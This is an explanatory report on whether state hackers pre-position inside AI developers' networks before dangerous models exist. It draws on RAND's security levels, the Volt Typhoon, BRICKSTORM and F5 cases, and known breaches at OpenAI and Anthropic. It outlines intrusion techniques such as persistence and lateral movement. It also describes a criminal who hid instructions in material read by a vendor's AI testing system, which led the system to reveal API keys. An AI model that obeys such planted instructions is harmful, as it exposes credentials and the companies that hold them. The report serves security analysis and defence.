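# State intrusions into AI developers' networks before valuable models exist

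## What is a pre-positioned intrusion, and why might it matter to an AI developer?

A pre-positioned intrusion is access to a computer network that an outsider gains and keeps for later use. In most network thefts, a criminal breaks in, takes what is there or locks it up for ransom, and then has little reason to stay. Intelligence services and military hackers can wait, and they sometimes enter a network years before it holds what they want.

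The most valuable thing an intruder could steal from a company that develops advanced AI is often a model the company has not built yet. Several of these companies have published policies that call for stronger security as their models become more capable, so the strictest protections arrive with the most dangerous model. A pre-positioned intruder would break in earlier, while security is weaker, and try to stay until that model exists.

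### From first entry to theft

In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service becomes interested in an AI developer whose current models are not worth much effort to steal. One of the developer's engineers has an old media player on a home computer. The service's hackers use a known flaw in the player to run their own code on the computer, and they record the engineer's work password as the engineer types it. A real breach at the password-storage company LastPass began similarly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, traces it to media software on an employee's personal computer, which had a flaw that could have been fixed by an update available for more than two years.

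The password gives the hackers a foothold, which is any working means of access inside a network. A foothold can also be a forged credential or an implant, a small hidden program that takes orders from outside. The hackers could lose access if the engineer changes the password or quits, so they create more footholds. They register a phone of their own as the engineer's second login device and leave an implant on a server that nobody looks at. Security specialists call techniques like these persistence, because they preserve access through reboots, password changes and partial clean-ups.

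The engineer's account gives the hackers access to little of interest. But an administrator logs in to the same server to maintain it, and the hackers collect the administrator's credentials there. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. The new credentials get the hackers into the identity system, which controls who can log in to what across the company and includes single sign-on (one login for many applications). Whoever controls that system can grant themselves almost any other access. From then on, the hackers hardly need malware, because they can use the company's own administration tools under the names of real employees. Defenders call this living off the land, and a search for foreign software finds very little of it.

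Then they wait, checking every few months that the access still works. Two years later the company trains a model that the service does want, and the hackers copy it out in small pieces over several weeks. If the company notices a month after that, the dwell time, which runs from an intruder's entry to discovery, is a little over two years. The company then has to evict the hackers, which means finding and removing the phone, the implant and every other foothold they added in the meantime, because they can return through any it misses.

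It is hard to tell from public evidence how often real intrusions last this long. RAND writes that most "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for well-resourced and patient hacking groups, persist for years before discovery. But it cites a 2017 study of how long secret software flaws survive, not how long intruders remain in a network. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, the published record understates the problem by an amount that nobody outside government can check.

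### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. As Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, the thief can also strip out the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage and copying them takes time and creates traffic that somebody might notice.

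Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for training a model, lack the bulk of model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the RAND report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that some insights can be explained in a few sentences of ordinary conversation, and that they are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's heads. Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to use, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to apply it. The weights of a model that a company will train in two years do not exist yet, but some of the methods for training it may already be in the company's files, where an early intruder could find them.

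An intruder might instead want to sabotage the training data or the model itself. Thiergart lists this as a separate threat and argues that the motive for it grows when rival countries are nearly even.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a corresponding security level for each, SL1 to SL5. These terms are now common in AI security.

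| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access to the target (insiders have fewer resources but real access) |
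| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

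Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It is more cautious about the effectiveness of SL5, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of the corresponding class, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

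The last column of the table is the most relevant to pre-positioning. RAND assumes that outside attackers up to OC3 start with no access to the organisation, while those at OC5, the strongest category, have access built up over decades. RAND does not specify where that access is. It could be in telephone networks or equipment makers rather than in any AI company, so the definition does not imply that an attacker is already inside a particular developer. From SL3 upwards, however, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have access nobody expected, and to make frequent compromise assessments, which are searches for signs of an intruder already in the network.

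In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. This was an informal estimate from someone who works with the companies' security teams, and the companies have had a year and a half to improve since. If the estimate was about right, most of them had defences designed to stop criminals but not even a routine state operation.

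### The argument in five steps

The worry about pre-positioned intruders comes down to a short argument:

1. States enter networks early, before the networks hold what they want.
2. Early access is worth having, and it can last.
3. Early access can reach the place where the developer will keep the weights.
4. Defenders find such access hard to detect and remove.
5. Therefore, security that a developer adds later may rest on ground an intruder already holds.

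The first four are empirical claims, and the evidence for them varies widely in kind and quality. The first is supported by a public history of state intrusions, but whether that history carries over to AI companies depends on what governments believe. Ladish and Heim (2022) pointed out early on, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term*, that a state that does not regard advanced AI as strategic, rightly or wrongly, has less reason to spy on its developers. Two years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in the essay series Situational Awareness that the Chinese leadership had not fully grasped the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts. If he was right, the companies had some time, but they were still exposed to ordinary commercial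 espionage, which can also leave footholds.

The second premise is partly about costs. RAND notes that once a state has hackers, tools and infrastructure in place, one more operation costs far less than building all of that did. This suggests that a foothold can be worth keeping even if the state expects little from it. But every use of a rare software flaw risks exposing it, and a service that uses its best tools on a company with nothing to steal may be unable to use them later.

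The third is an engineering matter, and developers have more control over it than over the others because they decide how and where to store the weights. The fourth is the hardest to test. Statistics leave out intruders whom nobody ever finds, and they don't show whether a network was clean or the search failed.

The conclusion requires all four premises to hold at the same company. Suppose a reader gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. That is far too low to declare a company compromised, but a company guarding a very dangerous model might still want to plan for that possibility.

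An intruder who is present at step 5 has not necessarily stolen anything. RAND's SL4 measures include limits, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Such a limit could hinder even an intruder who entered the network years before it was installed. Security added late to a compromised network may therefore be less effective than it appears but still useful.

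### Who has argued this

Warnings that developers should hurry go back several years, but most rest on the simpler reason that strong security takes a long time to build. Ladish and Heim wrote in 2022 that it is hard to add later. RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years, and advises companies that must climb several levels quickly to start the slow measures alongside the basic ones. Situational Awareness makes the same point more urgently. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if AGI was three or four years away in 2024, work on protecting its weights had to start immediately because it would require new hardware and redesigned computing clusters.

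The most detailed version comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of requirements chosen because they take a long time to meet, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

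None of this requires an intruder to be inside already, and neither does early theft, Aschenbrenner's other main concern. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good, but that the companies were already working out the methods behind AGI, so those methods needed the highest protection years before the weights did. A spy could steal the methods in a single visit.

Harris and Harris (2025) come closest to making the full argument in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, a report by two brothers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They say China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, a claim that relies heavily on unnamed interviewees. They warn of a late race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on hardware and software that China has already compromised, and they call for a new data centre with security designed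 in from the start. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article for *Time*, quotes Edouard Harris on the prospect of dozens of sites that nobody can retrofit to the necessary standard. Besides footholds in networks, the brothers’ idea of compromise includes Chinese-made power equipment, the small chips that manage servers, and employees whom the Chinese government can pressure through relatives, so a new data centre with the same suppliers and staff would still have many of these weaknesses.

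The two lines of reasoning call for different work. If lead time is the only problem, a developer can order the hardware and construct the buildings now, leave its everyday network much as it is, and move when the dangerous model is near. If there may be an intruder in the everyday network, that plan is risky, because any of the code, data and people's accounts moved to the new network during those six months could bring the intruder along.

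## Do states break in years before they need the access?

The best public evidence that states do this comes from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government and several allies attribute to the Chinese state. The group has spent years inside the networks of power, water and communications companies, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a crisis or war. Other long intrusions look more like ordinary spying, and it is less clear that a state would break in to get something its victim has not made yet.

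### Volt Typhoon

The fullest official account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA issued it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners, including agencies from four allied countries. American investigators had come across the group while helping its victims, most of them in communications, energy, transport and water. The victims were on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. Some were small organisations with little security expertise that served a larger company or an important location.

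The hackers usually began by studying the target's network, its security and the habits of its staff. They then exploited a flaw in a device at the edge of the network, such as a router or firewall. This was sometimes a known flaw that the victim had not fixed and sometimes a zero-day, a flaw that the device's maker does not yet know about. Once they had an administrator's credentials, they logged in through the victim's remote-access service and moved to a domain controller, a server that checks logins on a Windows network. There they copied the database of user names and scrambled passwords, which they could crack later on their own computers.

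From then on they relied on tools already present in the networks. They deleted selected logs, and in some networks they seem to have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login might have set off an alarm. The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, so it must have entered those by early 2019.

The agencies inferred a plan from what the hackers did with their access, not from the five years they stayed. A spy with full control of a network would normally read mail and copy documents, but Volt Typhoon mostly went quiet, exploring the network and returning from time to time to steal the passwords again. CISA says the group probably copied the login database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and copied it twice in nine months at another. These repeated thefts suggest that the group meant to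 return, since it had little other reason to keep collecting fresh passwords without using them.

The hackers also moved towards control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. At one water utility they spent nine months working their way to a server beside the control systems. It held saved connection settings for treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another network they got into one control system and could have moved on to a second. The files they did take included diagrams of electrical switching equipment and other documents that would help somebody cause physical damage.

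The American agencies concluded from all this, with high confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services. That is still a judgement about intentions. In *Major Cyber Incident* (2026), a case study for a European research project, Bamber and Shelley note that Microsoft had reached a similar judgement in May 2023 with only medium confidence. They call the operation a long-running espionage campaign that others have assessed as preparation for a conflict over Taiwan.

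One victim, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, serves two small towns in Massachusetts. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the hackers got into the utility's network in February 2023, about 300 days before the FBI warned it of a possible break-in that November. Dragos, the industrial security firm that investigated, found them moving between machines close to the control systems. Dragos reported that they had taken no sensitive customer data, but SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* adds that they stole information about the control systems.

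This fits the agencies' interpretation well, because a utility that small has few secrets to interest a foreign intelligence service. The break-in also seems to have taken little effort. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a trade-press article, attributes it to a firewall flaw that was already a year old. It credits the separation between the office and control networks with keeping the hackers out of the control network. That separation may have been incomplete, since Dragos lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's earlier problems. Dragos was promoting its own product when it published the case.

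Volt Typhoon's campaign has continued despite publicity. After American authorities broke up one of its networks of hijacked routers in early 2024, the group relied more heavily on a replacement that it had begun using in late 2023. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, describes the replacement from research by Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen. The hackers reach their victims through chains of hijacked devices that they assemble and take apart every day, and they can build a new chain in under two minutes. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including utilities, government bodies, defence contractors, universities and IT firms, so the group's interests extend beyond infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who said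 the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities. The government behind the group presumably expects the access to be valuable, since it still funds this much concealment three years after the group's exposure.

Other official findings from 2026 provide less evidence that states break in early and wait. In April, CISA and agencies from several countries warned that Chinese groups including Volt Typhoon were using hijacked home and office devices to spy and steal data, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). In August, the Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains belonging to two China-linked platforms that hackers had used against the Senate, federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* names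 NASA and the Federal Reserve among the targets and quotes a former White House cyber official who thinks China is "doubling down". But the Senate and the Federal Reserve have information worth stealing today, so a spy would want access to their networks whether or not a crisis was coming.

### BRICKSTORM and the break-in at F5

The hackers behind a second campaign stole a great deal from the start. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Google's security consultants had been investigating since March 2025. The victims were mainly American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and companies that run software for their customers over the internet. Google suspects a group with links to China, and named the campaign after the group's main implant, BRICKSTORM. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average.

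They managed this partly by putting the implant on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines, which generally cannot run the security software that companies install on laptops and ordinary servers. Many companies have no complete list of such devices, let alone anyone watching them. The intruders typically worked through one implant and kept two or more other devices in reserve.

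At some companies, the hackers read the email of developers and system administrators. At others, they read the email of people whose work related to China's economic or intelligence interests. They also logged in to internal code stores and downloaded whole projects. Google's analysts thought the hackers wanted information on national security and trade from law firms, and source code from technology companies so they could search it for new zero-days. The analysts had high confidence that the hackers attacked online software providers to reach the providers' customers or their data. Earlier campaigns such as SolarWinds and Cloud Hopper had also reached customers through suppliers.

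A few months later CISA, the National Security Agency and Canada's cyber agency published their own analysis. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that the campaign goes back to at least 2022 and that Google believes it hit dozens of American organisations, not counting their customers. A CISA official, Nick Andersen, warned of "potential sabotage". Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike had seen nothing destructive, but thought the stolen data would help a state map its targets' systems and position itself for later operations. The same implant could copy email now and shut down a server later, and investigators cannot tell from the implant alone which its owner intended.

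The American company F5 makes BIG-IP, a product that many large organisations use to direct network traffic and control access to their applications. In October 2025 it disclosed in a filing with the US financial regulator (F5's *Form 8-K*, 2025) that it had learned on 9 August of a state-backed intruder. The intruder had "long-term, persistent access" to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP, and stole files that included part of the product's source code, details of flaws that F5 was still working on, and configuration information for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no sign that anyone had altered its code.

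The filing does not give the length of the access or name the state behind it. People F5 had briefed said the break-in began in late 2023 (Claims Journal, 2025), so the access would have lasted a little under two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that F5 had sent its customers a guide to hunting for BRICKSTORM, so the hackers who use that malware may have been responsible.

Much of what the hackers took from F5 would be most useful against its customers. CISA ordered federal agencies to secure their F5 products at once. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's reasoning that the hackers could search the source code for undiscovered flaws, write attacks tailored to them, and use those attacks to collect credentials and gain lasting access to other networks. *Nation-State Actor Steals F5 Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities*, from Palo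 Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet. F5 said it knew of nobody exploiting its undisclosed flaws, but the theft gave the hackers material for attacks on organisations they might not have chosen yet.

### Why an intruder stays

These cases involve at least three motives, which often overlap within a single campaign.

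Volt Typhoon apparently keeps access to networks so that it can disrupt them later. In *The Cyber Gap*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China built its hacking forces to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict. An intruder with this purpose needs its access to work on a particular day and has good reason to do as little as possible before then.

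Continuous espionage requires more activity. The intruder stays because new information keeps arriving, as it did in the mailboxes that the BRICKSTORM hackers read. Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China, spied on telephone companies in a similar way. An intruder can keep access until 2028 without having planned to, as long as what it steals each month justifies the risk of staying for the next.

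A service may also collect access without a particular use in mind, in case it becomes useful later. A foothold in a software provider could give it a way into any of the provider's customers, and F5's source code could help it break into any organisation that uses the relevant device. This is plausible because, as RAND points out, one more operation takes few extra resources for a state that already has the tools and staff. It is also the hardest motive to demonstrate, because an unused foothold looks much the same whether or not its owner has a plan for it.

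A hacker waiting for a future AI model would probably behave like Volt Typhoon, staying quiet, refreshing stolen passwords and gradually moving towards the most valuable systems. But the decision to break in would be different, because when China entered an American water utility, it knew that the utility mattered and would still be supplying water in five years. An intelligence service waiting for a model has to predict which company will build it, and be confident enough in that prediction to spend hackers' time on it.

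Collecting access requires much less foresight. An intelligence service could establish footholds at a dozen promising technology companies, check on them occasionally and use its access to whichever company succeeds. This motive comes closest of the three to waiting for a model that does not exist. But the public evidence for it comes mostly from intrusions into suppliers, whose customers were already worth attacking.

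A state that broke into an AI developer's network to steal current research, and went unnoticed, would still have access when the company finished a more dangerous model. Such espionage seems the most likely of the three routes into an AI lab, because the state would benefit from the stolen research right away. It is also the riskiest for the intruder, because every file taken out of the network is another chance for somebody to notice.

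### Weaknesses in the evidence

Volt Typhoon's victims were already valuable when the group broke in, and only the occasion for using the access lay in the future. Even in Littleton, which hardly anyone would have called a strategic target, the pumps and power lines were as open to disruption in 2023 as they would be in a war. None of the cases above shows a state breaking in for something that the victim had not yet made. Google says the BRICKSTORM hackers copied source code to find flaws in existing products, though they may have hoped to see future ones.

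How much this matters depends on how one reads the first premise. If it means only that states gain access to networks and hold it for years before using it for its main purpose, the Volt Typhoon case makes it close to certain, well above the 70 percent in the earlier example. If it means that states do this to reach assets that do not yet exist, the premise is an extrapolation. That extrapolation is reasonable for the best-known AI developers, which a foreign service could easily identify as future targets, but weaker for a start-up that nobody expects to lead the field.

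The public record is also a poor guide to how often intrusions last. Companies and governments rarely publish accounts of break-ins that failed, or of footholds that stopped working when someone replaced an old server. Some intruders also remove their traces. Yoder and colleagues report that the BRICKSTORM hackers had deleted their implants from several victims' systems, and that investigators found the implants only in old backups.

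Even an honest and complete search would find a disproportionate number of long intrusions, because they are there to be found for longer. Suppose a group breaks into 100 networks a year, loses access to 90 of them after a month and keeps access to the other ten for two years. On an average day it is inside 7.5 of the short-lived ones (90 × 1/12) and 20 of the long-lived ones (10 × 2). Investigators who found every intrusion in progress that day would see that 73 percent were long-lived, although only 10 percent of the group's break-ins last that long. A developer that wants to know whether a foothold gained today will survive until its dangerous model exists needs the share of all break-ins that last, but published investigations give something closer to the share among intrusions in progress.

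Other gaps may instead make the record understate how many intrusions occur and how long they last. The 393-day average covers only intruders who were eventually found. In many of those cases, the hackers had been inside for longer than the victim kept logs, so investigators could not establish how they first got in, and some may have arrived earlier than the surviving evidence suggests. Andersen assumes there are BRICKSTORM victims whom officials have not reached. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies to keep finding traces for at least two years. The lead researcher on the Volt Typhoon study told Kapko that its findings were not a complete census.

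No one can calculate the net effect of these biases. The published cases show that Chinese state hackers regularly keep access for a year, at technology companies as well as utilities, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that any one foothold will last that long. A patient intelligence service can accept a low chance of that, though, because it can break in again after losing a foothold.

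Hackers may also stay quiet in a network for months only to avoid being caught or removed. Techzine's *Hackers were two years inside F5*, which relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the hackers did nothing for months while they waited for the company's logs to expire, so that nobody could reconstruct the break-in. From outside, this would have looked the same as waiting for a target to become valuable. Google's investigators found a copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The hackers had installed it after the victim began investigating them, which suggests that they hoped to outlast the clean-up.

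Sometimes an intruder stays a long time because nobody checked the device where they were hiding, so dwell time depends on the defender's attention as well as the attacker's patience.

The evidence that Volt Typhoon planned ahead is stronger than most, because the group spent years collecting passwords without using them and repeatedly moved towards control systems. Some of this activity could still be reconnaissance by a military that wants to understand its opponent's infrastructure and has not decided what to do about it. In the BRICKSTORM and F5 cases, there is good evidence that the intruders kept their access for a long time, but much weaker evidence that they had planned far ahead.

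The absence of a plan is only partly reassuring for an AI developer. Hackers who broke into a technology company in 2023 to look for software flaws could have received new orders by 2026 and used the same access to carry them out just as well. Any reason to be interested in the company in 2023 would have been enough.

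## What is publicly known about intrusions into AI developers?

As of December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state held long-term access to the network of a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The public record consists mainly of shallow breaches by people with no known link to a state and phishing by suspected Chinese hackers that seems to have failed. There is also a claim that China is already inside every leading lab, but nobody has published technical evidence for it.

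### Breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in the spring of 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

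That belief may well be right, but the FBI, which might have recognised a foreign intelligence service's methods, had no chance to check it. This breach is the closest of those known at AI developers to a theft of algorithmic insights. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

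In Anthropic's best-documented case, a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and rate examples for training, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. This gave them an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

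The contractors could query the model but not copy it. They came in through the vendor's environment and reached no weights or customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document in which Anthropic disclosed the incident. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worried most that somebody had used the access for distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.

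In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about the access route, and Anthropic closed it within hours. Its own monitoring had apparently missed weeks of unauthorised use, even though the contractors were presumably making less effort to hide than a state service would.

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to the trade publication eSecurity Planet, the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both companies agree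 that the agents got in, although Cathedral, which sells security, has a reason to exaggerate the intrusion and Anthropic has a reason to play it down.

A month earlier, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, hacked OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme. Neither intrusion involved a hostile state, but both are evidence that it takes little effort to get into some part of a developer's systems. An intelligence service with hundreds of specialists can presumably get at least as far as three researchers did, and it has no reason to announce it.

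### Attempts from outside

The clearest sign of state interest is a phishing campaign from 2024. In May of that year the email security company Proofpoint described messages sent to fewer than ten people, all seemingly connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The sender claimed to have trouble with an AI tool and attached a file that would install SugarGh0st, a program for controlling computers remotely. It is a variant of a tool that Chinese-speaking hackers have used for years. Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it did not confidently attribute the campaign to a state. It reported no successful infection.

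That October OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group, which it called SweetSpecter, had tried to install SugarGh0st on its employees' computers. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help. Proofpoint's and OpenAI's accounts are similar enough that they may describe the same campaign, so they should not be counted as two independent signs of Chinese interest.

OpenAI said its security controls had stopped the emails from reaching employees' corporate inboxes. But the hackers had also written to personal addresses, which a company's filters do not cover. OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and reported no compromise. The attempt therefore appears to have failed, although for the personal accounts that conclusion depends partly on what employees noticed and remembered.

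Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign in which a Russian-speaking criminal sought access to a pre-release Claude model. The criminal, who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process. This caused the system to reveal the credentials it held, including API keys for several companies' models. The criminal then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the attacker never compromised its own systems.

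So there is a market for unreleased models, at least among criminals. But this attacker did not work like a patient intruder. Attacking thirty companies in four days is easy to detect, and the attacker used AI models, including Claude, to do it. Anthropic could therefore observe the operation in a way that it could not observe an intelligence service using its own tools.

### The claim that China is inside every lab

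Harris and Harris went far beyond this record in April 2025, when they wrote that all frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They had spent more than a year interviewing lab insiders, data-centre specialists and people with national security experience, most of whom they did not name. They mention a theft of intellectual property from a large technology company's AI data centre, but do not identify the company or the thief. They also relay a former OpenAI researcher's account of security holes, including one the company allegedly knew about for months without fixing. OpenAI called such claims outdated.

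An insider's description of an unfixed security hole is good evidence that somebody could have broken in. Most employees could not know whether anybody did, because a competent intruder would be invisible to them too. Much of the brothers' case seems to be an inference from weak defences, a capable opponent and a strong motive.

Perrigo reports that *Time* saw a redacted version of Harris and Harris's report and that, according to the brothers, the full version circulated inside the White House. The redacted passages could contain proof of an intrusion or instructions for attacking a data centre, and either would be a good reason to remove them. CISA and Google published findings on Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM that described the intruders' tools and techniques in enough detail for other defenders to search their own networks. Harris and Harris published nothing of that kind about any lab.

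The claim is harder to support because it covers all the frontier labs. If there were five labs and their chances of being compromised were independent, being 95 percent sure that China is inside all of them would require being about 99 percent sure of each. The chances are not really independent, since one service might be targeting all the labs with the same tools, so the required confidence in each is somewhat lower. It would still be hard to justify that much confidence from anonymous interviews.

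"Penetrated" is also a vague word. Given the brothers' broad idea of compromise, a lab with one informant on its staff would arguably count as penetrated. That would be serious, but it would not give China a foothold in the network that could last until a more dangerous model exists.

The weaker claim that Chinese hackers have been inside at least one leading lab at some point seems likely to be true. They have spent a year or more inside other technology companies, and according to the security firm CrowdStrike they were the biggest espionage threat to the sector in the year to June 2026. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, includes that assessment and a New York Times report that suspected Chinese hackers had got into sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is correct, two agencies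 with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI company have failed to keep the hackers out.

### How well protected the companies are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop criminal syndicates but not state agencies. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

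Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to the precise rating, because many of the measures that separate one level from the next, such as who can read the weights and how fast data can leave a server, are hard to judge from outside. An assessor without access could miss mistakes as well as good controls.

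The objection does not help Anthropic much on the question of states, because Anthropic agrees with the assessors there. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the security of model weights. The protections belong to ASL-3, a standard from Anthropic's safety policy that is easily confused with RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the appendix, they cover cybercriminals, hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws. The company adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

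"Out of scope" here means that Anthropic does not claim its protections would hold, not that they would be useless or that the company would ignore such an attack. The appendix lists ten controls, including a cap on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys and a requirement that cloud administrators log in again every hour. Several of these would slow a state down. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten from the public version and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have known gaps.

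The scope of Anthropic's security standard has changed little while its models have improved a great deal. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the security measures as protection against non-state threats. Fifteen months later, the same standard protected Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased model used only inside the company. thezvi thought the theft of the unreleased model would be extremely bad and objected to leaving states out of the standard's scope. Anthropic expects protecting its models to get harder because it is adding computing sites at providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it closes off other ways of misusing or copying the models.

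The ratings suggest slow progress. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were moving into SL3, and a year and a half later two of the richest had apparently not quite finished the move. Money is part of the explanation. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. But better security also hinders research. In Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen lists the measures needed: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could all slow the development of new models, so a company in a race will be tempted to put them off.

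A low rating means that a successful break-in is more likely and that the company is more likely to miss one, but it does not show that anybody has broken in.

### Has anyone confirmed a state foothold?

There is no public case of a state getting inside an AI developer's network and staying there, which is the kind of pre-positioned intrusion that would threaten a future model.

| Case | State behind it? | Inside the developer's network? | Evidence of long-term access |
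|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | OpenAI believed not | Yes, internal messaging | None published |
| SugarGh0st phishing, 2024 | Suspected China-based group | No known success | None |
| Contractors' API key, 2026 | No known link | No, only use of the models | Several weeks |
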